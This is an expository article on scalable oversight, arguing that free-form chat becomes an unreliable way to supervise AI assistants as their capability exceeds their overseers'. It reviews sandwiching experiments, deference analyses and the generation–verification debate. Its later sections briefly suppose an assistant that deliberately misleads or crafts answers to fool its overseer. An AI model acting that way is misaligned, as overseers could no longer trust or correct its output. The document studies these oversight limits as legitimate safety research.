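# Why chat assistance is expected to fail as AI models outgrow the people who oversee them

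## Overseeing a model that knows more than its overseer

People supervise AI models largely by reading their output and judging how good it is. This becomes hard when the model knows more about the subject than the person judging it. The person can still ask for explanations and press the model on doubtful points, and this helps with many questions. But many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, expect conversation to become a poor way to supervise models as they improve.

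Medical advice shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) presented 115 people in an online survey with a case in which someone with a headache and disturbed vision asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot replied that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and advised rest and water. The researchers had classed this reply as inaccurate, based on their own reading of standard medical knowledge and without a clinician's review. Of the participants, 48 doubted that the reply was accurate, 41 thought it was, and 26 took neither side.

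The participants saw a single reply and could not respond to it. A real user could ask which other symptoms would suggest something worse and check whether they have them. They could also ask for the reasoning, or start a new conversation to see whether they get the same advice. Some of these checks provide real evidence, because users can observe their own symptoms, and if two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But users lack the medical knowledge to judge the most important claim, that their pattern of symptoms is harmless, and every further reply about it comes from the source whose reliability is in doubt.

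A clear explanation is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 answers from a language model of that period, then showed online participants a selection of them alongside answers by doctors. Participants rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and easier to understand (4.56 against 4.32 on a five-point scale).

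### Overseer, assistant and the gap between them

The user in this example is an *overseer*, the one who must judge whether a stronger model's output is right. A weaker model that people already trust can also be the overseer. The *assistant* is the stronger model that the overseer consults, and its claims may be false. The *capability gap* is how far the assistant exceeds the overseer in the knowledge and skill the task requires.

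The gap in ability between a model and its overseer depends on the two models and the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker models to judge stronger ones and measured how many problems each could solve alone. On a set of abstract puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, the stronger model in another pair solved 74% and its judge solved 65%.

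Even experts can be less accurate than the model they oversee. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested an OpenAI reasoning model on diagnosis, partly with real cases from a Boston emergency department. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model, o1, found the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians. Such an assistant is more accurate than its overseer on average but still misses about one case in three, so the overseer can neither ignore it nor simply believe it. Answers can be worse on topics prone to misinformation. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) covers a test of several popular chatbots on such topics,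 in which researchers judged nearly half of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods of supervision that keep working when a model knows more than its overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to supply reliable labels, reward signals or critiques even after models reach broadly human-level performance. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two problems under it. Frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. A larger budget pays for more evaluations, but more evaluations do not solve the second problem if, for example, a layperson has to judge a course of chemotherapy.

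In 2025 Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Elasky and colleagues report that success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes this line of work from the design of particular oversight methods.

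### What counts as chat

*Chat assistance* is free conversation between an overseer and an assistant, with no fixed roles, no opponent and no rule about what must be shown. The overseer can still be strategic. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help and could press a button that cleared the conversation from the model's context. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset after each one, so that an earlier answer could not influence the next. One participant described mixing strategies and resets as a way to cross-examine the assistant. This was still chat assistance, because the participants decided what to ask and when to stop, and nothing required the assistant to expose its own weak points.

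If a rule requires a second model to attack every answer before the overseer decides, the exchange becomes a *structured protocol*, a procedure that fixes who says what and what the overseer checks. Elasky and colleagues also use a structured protocol, but with a milder rule that lets the second model agree or disagree with the answer as long as it takes a position. A user who pastes an answer into another chatbot and asks it to find faults is doing something similar, but this is still chat as long as the step is optional and no rule requires the other model to object.

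A chat window does not show that a system relies on free-form chat. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps non-experts specify a website by taking them through a tree of small questions. Users mostly choose between options or rank them, and can say they do not know. They converse with a model throughout, but the procedure determines what comes up next, so the researchers used free-form dialogue as a separate baseline.

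In chat, an overseer finds a flaw only if they ask a question that exposes it or the assistant points it out unprompted. A user who has never heard that a visual disturbance can be a warning sign may not think to ask about one.

### Acting on an answer and training on it

An overseer's mistake can do harm directly. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* recounts how a 60-year-old took sodium bromide, which he bought online, as part of a change of diet. After three months he arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, which revealed the mistake.

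When developers train a model on its overseer's verdicts, those verdicts also shape the model's later outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of outputs. Developers train a *reward model* to predict the annotators' preferences, then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes this process and notes that it assumes human judgements, suitably combined, yield a valid training signal. Training on AI feedback replaces the annotators with a model, which is often given written principles to apply.

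Errors in the verdict then become errors in the reward. Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to endorse a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because endorsing it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That seems fair if such rejections are scattered, but less so if annotators regularly mark down answers they cannot follow, a possibility that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) raises for models more capable than their annotators. Training would then steer the model away from some of its best answers.

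This can happen even when the annotators are right more often than wrong. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). The more lopsided the vote, the larger the implied difference in quality. But a vote can be close because the difference is hard to see, even if it is large. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's merits are subtle. With 100 votes on each pair, A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 95 to 5. Every majority is correct. When all pairs receive equally many votes, however, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it places B above A, by 144 wins to 102. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of wrong ranking from correct majorities as a central failure of learning from evaluators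 with limited attention.

Not all training depends on an overseer in this way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run a program against tests, without anyone reading each response. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long sequences of actions mostly lack such checks, so the reward comes from human judges or from models that stand in for them. Direct human evaluation grows more costly as the outputs get longer.

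### Sandwiching

Researchers testing an oversight method can't tell whether it worked if nobody can tell whether the assistant is right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.

Bowman and colleagues describe an experiment involving non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand what the task is but lack knowledge or skill that it needs, so they can neither do it reliably nor supervise a model that does. The model has most of the necessary ability but does not reliably apply it as people want. The experts can do the task and grade the result. The non-experts work with the model, using the technique under study, until they believe it performs well. The experts grade the output only after that. The researchers then use the grades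 to revise the technique and try again.

The design is valuable because the experts stay out until that point. The non-experts represent humanity at a later date, when models may know more than the best specialists and there will be no one to ask. If expert labels or writings enter the procedure, the experiment measures ordinary supervision by experts. In an example close to the headache case, which Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, non-clinicians try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature at any stage. They might accept only answers that the model repeats consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. But a model that has absorbed debunked research as well as sound research can give consistent answers that are wrong. In an experiment, the experts would catch this before it reached a patient.

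A success would show that people can get trustworthy work out of an untrustworthy model on a task they have not mastered, and have good grounds to believe they have done so. The eventual aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without experts to correct it. It is less certain how far a success would carry over to models more capable than any expert. A model that only makes mistakes is easier to oversee than one that tries to mislead, and the gap between laypeople and specialists may differ in kind from the gap between specialists and a superhuman system.

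The experts at the top of the sandwich can also know too little. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that experts specialise ever more narrowly, so no single person may be able to answer a hard problem that spans several fields. Its proposed method uses weaker judgements, in which each specialist says only that a particular option is wrong.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type using plain chat as the technique. It worked better than they expected for such a simple method, but they did not conclude that it would be enough for more capable systems.

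### Two ways for chat to fail

Researchers who expect chat assistance to fail argue that it helps only while the overseer can check the assistant's claims with less effort than it would take to produce them. As the capability gap widens, they expect this to be true of fewer of the claims that decide an answer, until the overseer is taking answers on trust.

"Fail" can mean that the overseer and assistant together do no better than the assistant alone. Let p be the share of yes-or-no questions the assistant gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the overseer overturns, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer overturns by mistake. Together they are right on a share p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c, which exceeds p only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a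 right one. At 99%, the factor is 99. An overseer who improves a weak assistant's accuracy can therefore reduce a strong one's while being just as careful.

In the headache scenarios of Denecke and Gabarron's survey, about 42% of participants disagreed with the inaccurate reply, and an average of 13% disagreed with the two accurate ones, a ratio of 3.3. If their disagreement had worked as a veto, it would have improved an assistant that was right less than about 77% of the time and harmed a more accurate one. This threshold is rough and cannot be generalized, because it comes from three fixed replies without any dialogue. The ratio might have been higher if participants could have questioned the chatbot.

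Zhou and colleagues tested dialogue, scoring website specifications by the share of the user's requirements they met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, free-form conversation scored 0.359, compared with 0.464 for Google's coding tool working from the initial request alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly worse with conversation (0.565 against 0.597), while GPT-5 did slightly better (0.503 against 0.481). The comparison is suggestive at most, because another model played the user in these runs and the coding tools differ from plain chat in other ways, but it does show that talking to an assistant doesn't necessarily help.

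The other meaning of "fail" is that errors get past the overseer, who has no grounds to notice them. This can happen even when the overseer and assistant together outscore the assistant alone. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with the model's help beat the model alone but still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. Conversely, an overseer may find every flaw but be unable to supply a better answer, so that no error goes unnoticed but the pair does no better than the assistant. Someone who only wants good answers from an honest and very accurate assistant loses little by failing to improve on it, since they can let it answer alone. Unnoticed errors are more serious in training, where the model is rewarded for them, and more serious still if the assistant is trying to mislead. A good track record offers some protection, but only if somebody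 was able to check the answers in it.

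## The experiment that made chat the baseline

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran their experiment in 2022 to show that sandwiching studies were possible with the models of the time. They chose conversation as the technique because it was an obvious starting point, and called it a trivial baseline. Its success made it a reference point for later work on oversight, including a similar experiment that had the opposite result.

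### The tests and the participants

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Anthropic had trained it on human feedback to be helpful in dialogue. Participants used it on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of texts of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the whole text in its context.

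Participants were therefore short of knowledge on MMLU and short of time on QuALITY. The QuALITY text stayed on the screen, so they could search it to check the assistant's claims about it. They had nothing comparable to search on MMLU.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. One person in each group did far better unaided than the other four (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model's best result. The researchers thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. They excluded both because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, so each figure for people is based on four participants.

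The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each response so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. In a strict sandwiching experiment, nobody learns the correct answers until the end. Participants do not seem to have learned much from the feedback, since their average accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

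| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert humans, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best alone when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the attempt that a reward model scored highest. On MMLU, it also saw five solved examples first. A single person with the assistant beat this by about 10 percentage points on both tests. All eight participants scored above 71% with the assistant's help.

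Combining votes weighted by confidence added almost 9 points on MMLU when people worked alone but less than 3 when they had the assistant. On QuALITY, it added 1 point without the assistant and 9 with it. On MMLU, people with the assistant may have repeated the same mistakes because they consulted the same model about facts they could not check, so their votes no longer corrected each other. On QuALITY, they had a text to search and may have erred more independently. Four people per test are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

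The assistant also raised participants' average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY the rise was justified, because unaided participants had underrated themselves. On MMLU, confidence went from slightly below accuracy to about 5 points above it. The remaining errors were hard to spot from participants' own doubts. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the vote's 22 mistakes were among them.

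### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations on MMLU averaged 11 turns and two resets. Participants came to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question, so that an early wrong answer would not sway them. One participant had to classify a clause in a deed that restricted building to plots of at least two acres. They began with an open question about the clause, then reset the conversation and asked the assistant to define the legal terms in the answer options. After another reset, they described the clause again and asked which of the four options applied. The assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant had spotted a real error, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings.

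On QuALITY, where time was short, participants rarely reset the conversation. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the text for it. Even a paraphrase often included an unusual word, such as the name of a weapon, that led them to the right passage. The assistant was less useful for interpretation, such as identifying a story's message, where it tended to make things up.

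Searching for a quotation takes seconds and will expose a made-up one. Asking for definitions on MMLU is a weaker check, because it replaces one claim with several smaller ones that the participant still accepts on the assistant's word. This can help if the assistant is better at giving definitions than at applying them, which seems to have been true of this model.

Other techniques improved the assistant's answer without checking it. Participants got better results by asking it to work through a problem step by step, but a model can do this without a person. Step-by-step prompting was also part of the method that raised the model's own score on QuALITY from 59% to 67%. Bowman and colleagues noted that simple prompting strategies seemed to make the assistant argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. They added that this could point to ways of automating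 the effect. Any part of the participants' advantage that came from better prompting would disappear once models reasoned well by default.

### Why the researchers did not expect it to suffice

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons to doubt that plain chat would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems. One was that they had greatly simplified the problem by using questions with clear answers and by not training a model on what participants learned from the one they chatted with. Another was that similar multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had to some extent been trained on the task, whereas they expect oversight to matter most when a model does something quite unlike what it was trained to do.

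They also thought that showing participants the right answers had removed one of the main difficulties. Without that feedback, participants would have had to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough to use. Leaving out the two high scorers created a selection effect, because the assistant was least likely to help them. Conversation also draws out only what a model will say when asked. A model may know more, and other incentives or an examination of its internal workings might reveal it.

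The sixth reason was that participants sometimes made confident mistakes, which rules the method out when the stakes are high. In one example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant opened a new conversation with the assistant for each question, as others had recommended. The assistant first described children under democratic leadership as more cooperative and more satisfied. When asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, it said no and added that the democratic group had been the most productive. It also said no when asked about authoritarian leadership, which it called the least effective style. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

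The assistant ranked laissez-faire leadership last in one reply and authoritarian leadership last in the other, which was a warning sign. But in both replies it made the mistake that mattered, claiming that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most work, so starting afresh did not expose it. The false answer was also plausible, so a participant who did not already know the experiment had little reason to doubt it.

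### Answering what one knows

The participants' own accounts suggest that they beat the model by questioning it skilfully. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, using transcripts obtained from Bowman and colleagues of both the original experiment and a replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, people who asked more did worse, whereas one might expect them to do better if questioning produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. The difference was larger in the replication, at 3.6 against 5.8. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

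*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version of the paper published the following year, adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The researchers suggest that people may have answered if they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. *Deference* here means adopting the assistant's answer without a test that could have exposed an error. Someone who answers what they know and defers on the rest can score higher than the model, and higher than they would unaided, without ever catching a model error that they could not have avoided alone.

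On QuALITY, conversations were about as long for right answers (4.53 messages) as for wrong ones (4.54), and the replication showed no clear relationship either. Recchia and colleagues think the rule would not have helped there because nobody had time to read the text. That may be slightly overstated, since unaided participants scored 49% where guessing would give 25%, so they must have found some answers by skimming. But skimming left less time to question the assistant, and searching the text was a better option than deferring.

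The transcripts do not show that long conversations caused mistakes, because people ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. A long conversation could raise someone's chance of being right from 25% to 60% and still leave them less accurate than a person who knew the answer at once. The reanalysis does show that the MMLU result can be explained without the reported strategies.

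A rough calculation supports this. If participants knew some of the MMLU answers for certain and guessed among four options on the rest, they would have to know about 43% to score 57.2% unaided. If they then deferred to the assistant on the other 57%, and it answered those questions correctly at its overall rate (also 57.2%), they would score 75.6%. The measured score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since real knowledge comes in degrees and the assistant probably did worse on questions that people found hard. Still, the rule could have produced a gain of this size without any skilled questioning.

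The rule stops helping as models improve, because the gain comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. Take a person who knows 30% of the answers and defers on the rest. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, both on what the person knows and on what they don't, the team scores

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72,

or 72%, against 60% for the assistant alone. Now take a stronger assistant that is right on 99% of what the person knows and 90% of the rest. Alone it scores

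0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.927,

and the team scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93. The person's contribution has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 0.3. In general, it is k(1 − a), where k is the share of answers the person knows and a is the assistant's accuracy on those same questions.

The team's score has risen from 72% to 93%, but the person now catches a smaller share of the assistant's errors, so the higher score doesn't show that oversight has improved. The weaker assistant makes 40 mistakes in 100 questions, and the person corrects 12 of them, or 30%. The stronger one makes 7.3 mistakes on average, and the person corrects 0.3, or about 4%. The person accepts the assistant's wrong answers on the other seven.

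This assumes that people are always right when they think they know. If they are right only 95% of the time, the team with the stronger assistant scores 91.5%, which is worse than the assistant alone. With the weaker assistant, the same overconfidence would make little difference, and the team would still beat the assistant alone by more than 10 points.

How often people are right when models are wrong depends on the task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, from fact-checking to spotting deceptive behaviour. On 12.7% of the questions, groups of three unaided people, voting together, were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. An overseer who always knew which to believe could therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the researchers had deliberately chosen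 tasks on which models scored below 70%, and had rejected others because models were already close to perfect. The gain would have been small on the rejected tasks, because it can't exceed the model's error rate.

Choosing between the human's answer and the model's is also hard. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of doing it, and on average these did slightly worse than the better of the two sources alone. The model's help also seemed to make people less likely to contribute correct answers of their own. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. This comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop. If they did, the rule is even less promising than the arithmetic implies, because people lose some of their own correct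 answers when they see the model's.

### A test on questions that people could not answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was weak even by the standards of 2025. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model got exactly 75% right when asked directly, and each participant received three that it had answered correctly and one that it had not.

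Participants first gave their own answer and then talked to the assistant for as long as they liked. They could not use the internet. Their instructions included strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as resets and questions about specific facts, and a note that the assistant was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

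Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking freely with the model, they were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75% on its own. Those who had also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The arguments also did not produce a significantly larger improvement than conversation alone. The arguments did seem to help when the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. With or without the arguments, participants gained a lot from the assistant, but on average they would have done at least as well by asking it each question once and accepting the answer.

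Across the two groups, each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got it right. Since overall accuracy was 71%, they must have lost accuracy by rejecting about 18% of the model's right answers. They were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on an assistant that is right 75% of the time, they would have had to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With the same rejection rates, they would have improved on an assistant that was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

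Not all of those 72 successes came from good oversight. In 20, the assistant switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In six, participants had learned nothing useful and were right anyway, and in four they seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. One participant broke the rules by consulting an outside source, and one already knew the answer. In the remaining 40, participants caught the assistant contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or did both. Some people can evidently find the truth by questioning an unreliable source on a subject they do not know, but this did not happen often enough to make up for the right answers that participants rejected.

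The researchers also tested whether good questioning could be copied. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. It normally got 75% of these right, but reached 84.9% when imitating one participant who had held particularly long conversations, the best result. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model having more room to reconsider its first answer, much as it does when reasoning step by step, rather than to a new way of evaluating claims.

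Because the model was so weak, the experiment provides limited evidence about stronger ones. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough for attentive people to notice, but a model that makes the same mistake consistently, or misleads on purpose, would not reveal its errors this way. This suggests the experiment was too easy for the overseers in this respect, though it was hard in others. They were online workers who spent about seven minutes on each question and had nothing to check the assistant against, which is why the researchers added time for online research in their main experiment. The choice of questions also fixed the assistant's accuracy at 75%, so the experiment cannot show how the team's results would change as the assistant improved.

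Having only two options also makes the overseer's task easier in one way, because rejecting the assistant's answer leaves only the other one, which must be right if the assistant was wrong. With an open question, the overseer would have to find the error and then work out a better answer. But under a yes-or-no verdict, overseers get no credit for improving an answer that was only partly right, as people often do when they work with a model on a longer text.

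Evidence from a stronger assistant and a more realistic task points in a similar direction. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of clinical consultations, gave physicians an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which improved their performance modestly but still left them behind the best models working alone. Where physicians measurably used the assistant, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and the number of messages did not predict how well they did. They often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. So the physicians knew things that the assistant had missed, and much of the shortfall came from advice they did not take.

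## When checking an answer costs less than producing it

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants could check a quotation in seconds by searching the text, but they mostly had to trust the assistant's definitions. The *generation–verification gap* is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and checking a proposed one. Checking is easier for only some tasks, although people often sum up the gap as "verification is easier than generation".

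Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about equally hard, or harder to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

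### Who produces and who checks

This section's title can refer to three comparisons. Wei's examples mostly compare a person's effort to check an answer with the same person's effort to produce it. People delegate work partly because checking it takes them less effort than doing it.

Researchers often say a language model has a gap if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Developers can exploit this gap by training the model on its own judgements, but they can learn little from it about how well the model's users recognise good answers. A model might recognise a correct diagnosis that it would not have suggested, while its user could neither suggest nor recognise it.

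A person nearly always takes longer to check an answer than a model takes to produce it, since a model writes a page in seconds and a careful reader needs minutes. That alone does little harm. For the argument about chat, it matters more whether the person has the resources to check the answers the model can produce.

An answer can be easier for a person to check than to produce and still take too long to check in practice. The gap between checking and producing even widens once the person can't produce the answer at all. Suppose an overseer could solve a problem in ten hours or check a solution in two. An assistant that supplies the solution saves them eight hours. Now suppose they could never solve the problem, and checking a solution would take them a thousand hours. Checking is still easier than producing, but hardly anyone will spend a thousand hours on it, so the overseer has to accept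 the answer on trust or do without it.

### Problems that are quick to check by definition

Computer scientists define precisely what makes a problem easy to solve or easy to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains this with delivery routes. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the time grows with the square of the length, doubling the input roughly quadruples the time. If the time instead doubles with every item added, it is not polynomial, and fifty more items multiply it by about a million billion.

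The class *NP* contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the answer is no, no certificate passes the check. One example is deciding whether a round trip through a list of towns exists within a given distance. The certificate is a route, and the algorithm checks it by confirming that it visits every town and adding up the distances.

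Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything more. Most computer scientists believe it does, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly, but nobody has proved this. AI models proved a related statement about algebraic computation, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that this does not automatically prove P ≠ NP.

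By definition, a problem is in NP only if its yes answers are quick to check, so P ≠ NP would mean that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. People sometimes cite this as a reason to think that checking is easier in general, but it would not show that the questions people ask an assistant are of this kind. Many of those questions, such as what someone should do about a headache, do not specify exactly what counts as a solution.

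A small change in a claim can also make it much harder to check. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm that length. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, because it meant ruling out every other route.

By June 2003, researchers did not yet know whether Helsgaun's route was the shortest, but they had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. Helsgaun's was therefore at most 69 units too long, or less than a hundredth of one percent. An overseer who cannot confirm that an answer is the best may still be able to work out the most they could lose by accepting it.

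### An early statement of the assumption

Alignment researchers relied on this idea before today's chatbots existed. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI agents with reward models, on the assumption that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" could mean needing less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to its meaning in complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things people can't do themselves.

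Leike and colleagues noted that the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one fails for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone who can check answers can also find the right one by checking each in turn. If exactly one of n answers is right, this takes at most n − 1 checks. A yes-or-no question takes one check, and a question with four options, like those in Bowman's experiment, takes at most three, so producing an answer to the latter takes a person at most three times as much work as checking one. A sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so solving it could take vastly more work than checking a solution.

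They added that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Overseers ask for explanations in chat for much the same reason. However, the assumption was about judging outcomes, as when someone who cannot follow a game of Go can still see who won it. An explanation of a diagnosis consists of medical claims that its reader may be unable to judge.

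### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a task that is trivial to do but impossible to check in general. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints one word and ends is enough, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

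Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program will halt. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Christiano compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies requires very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but a twelve-inch pile is easy to make, so the person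 who asked can just request a taller one.

Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts only needs to recognise some programs that plainly do, such as those without loops or recursive calls, and can send back everything else. Suppose they receive a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Whether it halts depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, but they can ask for another program without settling that question.

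Vanessa Kosoy added in the same discussion that P and NP classify problems but leave open what form a proof of an answer should take. Someone who can choose the form can often make checking much easier. For example, a program could come with the number of steps it takes to stop, and the checker could confirm this by running it for that long, if that number is not too large. Similarly, it is very hard to tell from the product of two large primes alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer supplies the primes, the checker only has to multiply them, which is easy, and test that they are prime. Researchers found a polynomial-time test for primes in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

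Kosoy shows that, in general, checking an answer never has to be harder than producing it if the proof system can be chosen freely. The checker can accept an empty proof and run the producer's own method to see whether it finds an answer. This works if the checker can run that method and trusts it. An overseer who relies on an assistant can't assume that trust, because the assistant is the method and the overseer is trying to establish whether it is reliable.

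Sending back every answer that isn't plainly right protects the overseer from answers they know they don't understand, but it also means giving up some of the assistant's best work. Suppose an assistant can solve 100 problems, and the overseer can follow its solutions to 80 of them. If the other 20 have no simpler solution, the overseer has to go without them. A more capable assistant might solve another 100 problems, but if the overseer can't follow any of those solutions, it is no more useful than before.

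Checking offers less protection against a wrong answer that looks plainly right. Wentworth argued that checking is likely to be harder than producing when there is an adversary, because the checker must handle any possible input. An adversary would look for answers that fool the overseer, who would then have no reason to send them back. Wentworth added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death.

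Christiano answered that under such a penalty for errors nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Christiano also expected AI to help search for flaws, since a real flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out.

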